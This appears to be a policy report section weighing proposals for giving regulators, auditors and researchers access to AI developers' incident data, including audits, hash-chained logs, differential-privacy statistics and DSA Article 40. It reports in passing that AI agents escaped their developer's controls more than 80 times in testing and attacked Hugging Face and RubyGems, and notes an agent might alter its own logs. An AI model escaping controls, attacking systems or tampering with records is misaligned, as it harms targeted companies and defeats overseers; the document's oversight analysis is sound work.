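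## Giving outsiders access to AI developers' data: proposals and objections

Regulators and METR's researchers have both depended largely on what OpenAI chose to share. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office but not the RubyGems attack, and has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach.

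The table sets out six proposals for giving outsiders more of this evidence.

| Proposal | What data moves | Who receives it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider incident reports and investigations | Accounts of incidents, then records and testimony on demand | State officials | Exemption from freedom of information requests |
| Audits | Model internals, company records, staff interviews | Independent auditors | Non-disclosure agreements, viewing on site |
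| Tamper-evident logs | Digital fingerprints of the logs | An outside record keeper | The fingerprints do not reveal the contents |
| Usage statistics | Counts of how people use a model | Governments or the public | Random noise, and no figures for small groups |
| Researcher access | Internal data named in an application | Approved researchers | A regulator's vetting and security conditions |
| Protected reporting | Accounts of incidents and near misses | A regulator or neutral body | Confidentiality and relief from penalties |

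### Wider incident reports and powers to investigate

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, wants California to amend SB 53 so that developers must report certain events whether or not they hurt anyone. These include a model getting around its developer's controls, a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself, and unauthorised access to unreleased model weights. It is much easier to establish whether one of these events happened than to establish, as the present law requires, whether a deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The Hugging Face breach would clearly have been reportable under the amendment.

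The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including small and unreleased ones. SB 53 currently covers only models above its computing threshold, and public data do not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was above it. Developers would also have to report near misses and anything else they believed important to public safety.

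California's Office of Emergency Services could then compel records and testimony, tell the developer which questions to investigate, bring in outside experts and publish its findings. With these powers, it could have established when OpenAI first knew about RubyGems and DseWiki, which is still unclear. But such powers help only if officials use them, and by 2015 NHTSA had never used its power to inspect carmakers' early-warning records.

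Developers would have to keep the evidence of an incident for five years. This would not help if a developer had already deleted the relevant conversations, which it might do within 30 days, by the time it recognised the incident.

In November 2026 the state government published similar recommendations, which include more incident reporting and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. The recommendations have no force unless the legislature adopts them.

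### Audits with access to confidential records

Auditors can examine a developer's records at any time, whereas an investigation begins after something has gone wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check developers' safety claims using confidential information, including model internals, records of how the company makes decisions and interviews with staff. The auditors would examine the whole company, because even unreleased models can do harm.

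Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can vouch mainly for one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An AAL-4 audit could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

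An auditor comparing Takata's reports with its test data could have found the discrepancies, as two Takata engineers did. If Takata had also falsified the test data, an audit at AAL-2 might have missed it.

To protect trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI model could summarise material too sensitive for any auditor to read, although the auditor would then have to trust the model. They accept that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change often, so they want automated monitoring between audits and a new review after a major release or a serious incident.

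Keeping auditors independent is a harder problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers to get more work. California's recommendations would have the state license auditors and consider choosing which auditor evaluates which company. There is some evidence that this helps. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when they were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks than when factories chose and paid them.

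The auditors would also have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would stop a developer from passing on only the favourable parts, as Merck did with its analyses of deaths. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from compulsory audits, which is a reason to look for support for their argument from people with less at stake.

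### Tamper-evident logs for AI agents

Auditors and investigators need to know that nobody has altered the developer's records, and hashes are one way to check. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so anyone who alters an old entry has to recalculate all the later hashes to hide the change. If the developer sends its latest hash to an outside body every hour, that body will notice the change because the recalculated hashes will not match the ones it holds.

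The outside body never needs to see the log itself, so the method reduces users' privacy very little. It might have helped in the Benavides case. If Tesla's server had sent an outside body a hash when the crash snapshot arrived in 2019, the victims' lawyers could have used it to challenge Tesla's claim that it had never received the file.

The logs would also need a standard format, so that investigators do not depend on the developer to read them, as American police once depended on Toyota's single laptop. A useful entry would identify the model, the command it ran, the websites it visited, the safeguards in force and any other agents it contacted. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop also suggest that agents carry identifiers showing which developer is accountable for them. With such identifiers, RubyGems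 might have known in May, rather than September, whose agents were attacking it.

Hashes show that nobody has changed a log entry since it was written, but not that the entry was true or that the log was complete. A developer could presumably hide a run by leaving it out of the log. Hashes can also reveal that someone has deleted an entry, but they cannot restore the deleted entry. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify and control AI models in use. Major providers already use the basic technology for 15 of them, but those 15 are ready only if the company running the model cooperates.

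### Usage statistics that protect privacy

Officials can find out how common a problem is without reading anyone's conversations. Stein and colleagues list figures that governments could request, including the total volume of requests a model handles, its use by industry and region, and how often applications let it use tools such as a web browser. These figures would supply the denominator that the FDA lacked for infusion pumps. Companies may object that figures by industry or region would show competitors where to find customers, but this is a weak objection to releasing a single total.

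More detailed figures can expose individuals. If a table shows that one person in a small town asked a chatbot about a rare disease, the neighbours may guess who it was. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, mentions differential privacy as one way to reduce this risk. The developer adds random noise to each count before releasing it. In a common version that counts each user at most once:

average error in a count = 1 ÷ ε

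A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing any one person's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 1.1, and the average error is 10. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 50,000 medical questions, but if four people asked for help with a biological weapon, the published figure might be 0 or 20. So the method works well for common uses of AI and badly for the rare, dangerous ones that worry regulators most. Somebody would need to see the exact counts for those uses in confidence.

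A government could also have the AI developer run searches on its behalf, as the FDA does with insurers in its Sentinel system. Unlike those insurers, who do not make the drugs, the developer would be searching records of its own product, so an auditor would need to check the results.

It is also hard to tell from usage figures what people did with the answers. Nicholas points out that someone who asks a chatbot to write an email demanding payment of a debt may be running a scam or may find it awkward to talk to the debtor.

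### What 80 incidents can and cannot show

California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A state official who knew only that number could conclude that the problem keeps recurring and would be justified in asking what caused each incident. The official would need more information to judge how likely the next agent is to escape or whether the developer's controls are improving.

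Now suppose that the developer also has to report how many times it ran its agents.

| Agent runs | Incidents per million runs | Chance per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 80 | 1 in 12,500 |
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 10 billion | 0.008 | 1 in 125 million |

If 80 incidents occurred in 1 billion runs and the developer plans 5 billion runs next year, the official can now forecast about 400 incidents unless the developer's controls improve. A total of 200 would then be an improvement, even though the count had more than doubled. The official can also allow for chance. A count of 80 typically varies by about 9 (its square root), so 90 incidents in the same number of runs would not show that the agents had become more dangerous.

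Comparing two developers is harder, because there is no agreed unit of exposure for AI agents.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 80 | 80 |
| Agent runs | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Average length of a run | 2 minutes | 1 hour |
| Incidents per million runs | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Incidents per million hours | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Developer B's agents look ten times as dangerous as developer A's per run, but A's look three times as dangerous per hour. Neither measure is obviously right. An agent that works for longer has more opportunities to misbehave, but an hour spent editing a document offline is much safer than an hour spent testing cyberattacks. Officials would also have to decide whether the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face count as one incident or 700.

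All these rates count only the incidents the developer found, so the official also needs to know what share of runs the developer reviewed. An official who knew that share, the number of runs, their total length and the type of task could make a reasonable comparison, and none of this information would disclose a conversation.

### Researcher access: the record of Article 40

Independent researchers might notice problems that neither the developer nor the regulator had thought to count, as Nissen and Wolski did with GSK's trial register. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Before the act, researchers relied on the companies' goodwill. X (then Twitter) ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying what spread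 on its platforms, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Researchers can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and share counts. They need a national regulator's approval to get internal data, such as the results of a platform's tests of its algorithms. Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* describes the procedure in Ireland, where most of the large platforms are based. The regulator assesses the researchers and their project, then sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes, and a mediator may become involved. The regulator monitors the researchers afterwards and can withdraw their access.

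The results so far are poor. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for making its public data too hard to obtain. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to improve. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, reports that X had not given direct access to any of the researchers whose applications were listed in a public tracker. Some got repeated rounds of questions instead. When Matheson wrote in 2026, the Irish regulator had not yet sent any platform a formal request for internal data. That procedure was still new, so it may improve.

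Researchers also have to know what to request. Platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data, but they still produce the data by which researchers judge them, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*. A Commission official acknowledged that researchers would need to check the data against other sources, such as court documents. The act also does not define "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms exploit this by interpreting the term narrowly, as anonymous totals that they have defined in advance.

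Article 40 may already apply to ChatGPT. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports from a conference that ChatGPT now falls under the act as a search engine because it can search the web. Researchers might then be able to study, for example, how ChatGPT responds to people who mention suicide. They would probably learn nothing about agents that OpenAI tests internally, which caused the incidents of 2026.

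Users can also give researchers their own chat histories, which needs no vetting by a regulator. But the volunteers may not be typical users, and people planning crimes are unlikely to volunteer.

### Reporting without punishment

Developers might report more incidents if reporting did not expose them to penalties. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the EU could protect developers from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. Under a milder version, the AI Office would announce that it will treat developers who report all their incidents as acting in good faith. The EU's Code of Practice already states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

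The American aviation scheme is narrower than this comparison suggests. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing them. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. It is meant for individuals who make mistakes, and it would not have covered Boeing's failure to tell the FAA's training group about MCAS.

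An AI version could therefore start with employees. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, all employees are protected when they report that a developer has broken SB 53, but only those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. California's recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees. If the people who told Reuters about resistance to OpenAI's internal investigation were accurate, this might have helped them go to a regulator instead.

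Protecting companies is riskier, because a developer could report an incident mainly to avoid a fine for the carelessness that caused it. Leniency also has little effect when the penalty for failing to report is as small as it is under SB 53. Incidents that nobody has noticed will go unreported whatever protection is offered.

### The developers' case for narrow duties

Developers want the law to require reports of relatively few events. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that reportable incidents should be defined precisely and tied to specific harms or thresholds, because broad definitions would overwhelm officials with trivial reports and vague ones would lead each company to report different things. The forum would keep the sharing of near misses voluntary. It warns that companies will share less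 with one another if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report, and that very short deadlines produce unreliable analysis.

The forum's objection is partly right. NHTSA's analysts could not keep up with the complaints they already received. A developer cannot explain within 48 hours why an agent escaped, but it can report the escape by then and send the explanation later. The institute's main categories are also fairly precise. The objection is stronger against the institute's much vaguer proposal that developers report any event they consider important.

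The forum represents developers that would have to file the reports. It says the information they have shared with one another has led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Outsiders cannot check this claim. OpenAI's membership did not lead the company to tell RubyGems about the attack. The forum published its paper in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach.

Other critics objected to SB 53 itself. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that it made developers spend time on "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). This objection is weaker now that agents have broken into real companies, although a catastrophe of the size the law describes remains hypothetical. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues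 that a narrow law leaves room to experiment while experts still disagree about what dangerous behaviour is. That argument supports changing the definitions as evidence accumulates, which the institute would let the Office of Emergency Services do without new legislation.

The most serious objection is that a duty to disclose can discourage firms from looking for problems, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model. The institute would therefore require "reasonable" procedures for detecting incidents. This is a good answer in principle, but officials would have to decide what is reasonable for a company that runs billions of agents. Requiring developers to disclose the share of runs they review would at least expose the developers that review very few.

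### How far the comparison with other industries holds

As with drugs and cars, the developers of AI alone hold most of the safety evidence, and some harms may be visible only across many cases. Suppose people ask a chatbot 50 million medical questions a week and it recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 100,000 answers. It would give 500 dangerous answers a week, but each patient would see only one and might never learn that it was wrong. Doctors had the same difficulty with Vioxx, because a single heart attack in an older patient looked unremarkable.

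The privacy of conversations weakens the comparison, but less than developers might suggest, since drug regulators have long used patients' private records. However, removing the name from a medical record protects the patient fairly well, whereas a person can be recognisable from what they tell a chatbot even without their name. This favours running the regulator's queries where the data is held, and is a strong argument against sending complete logs to a government, which might misuse them or lose them to hackers.

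Some findings about AI are also dangerous to publish. A full log of how an agent broke into a company could help someone repeat the attack, whereas a report on Takata's propellant did not help anyone make another airbag explode. The institute suggests sending confidential warnings to developers with the same weakness and publishing anonymous findings. Secrecy can also do harm, as doctors found when the FDA kept reports about Guidant's defibrillators confidential. Software researchers often give a manufacturer about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and AI regulators could set a similar limit.

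There is no agreed unit of exposure, but regulators could reduce this practical problem by collecting several measures at once. A more fundamental difference is that an AI agent may be able to alter the record of its own actions, so developers would need to keep the logging system where the agent cannot change it.
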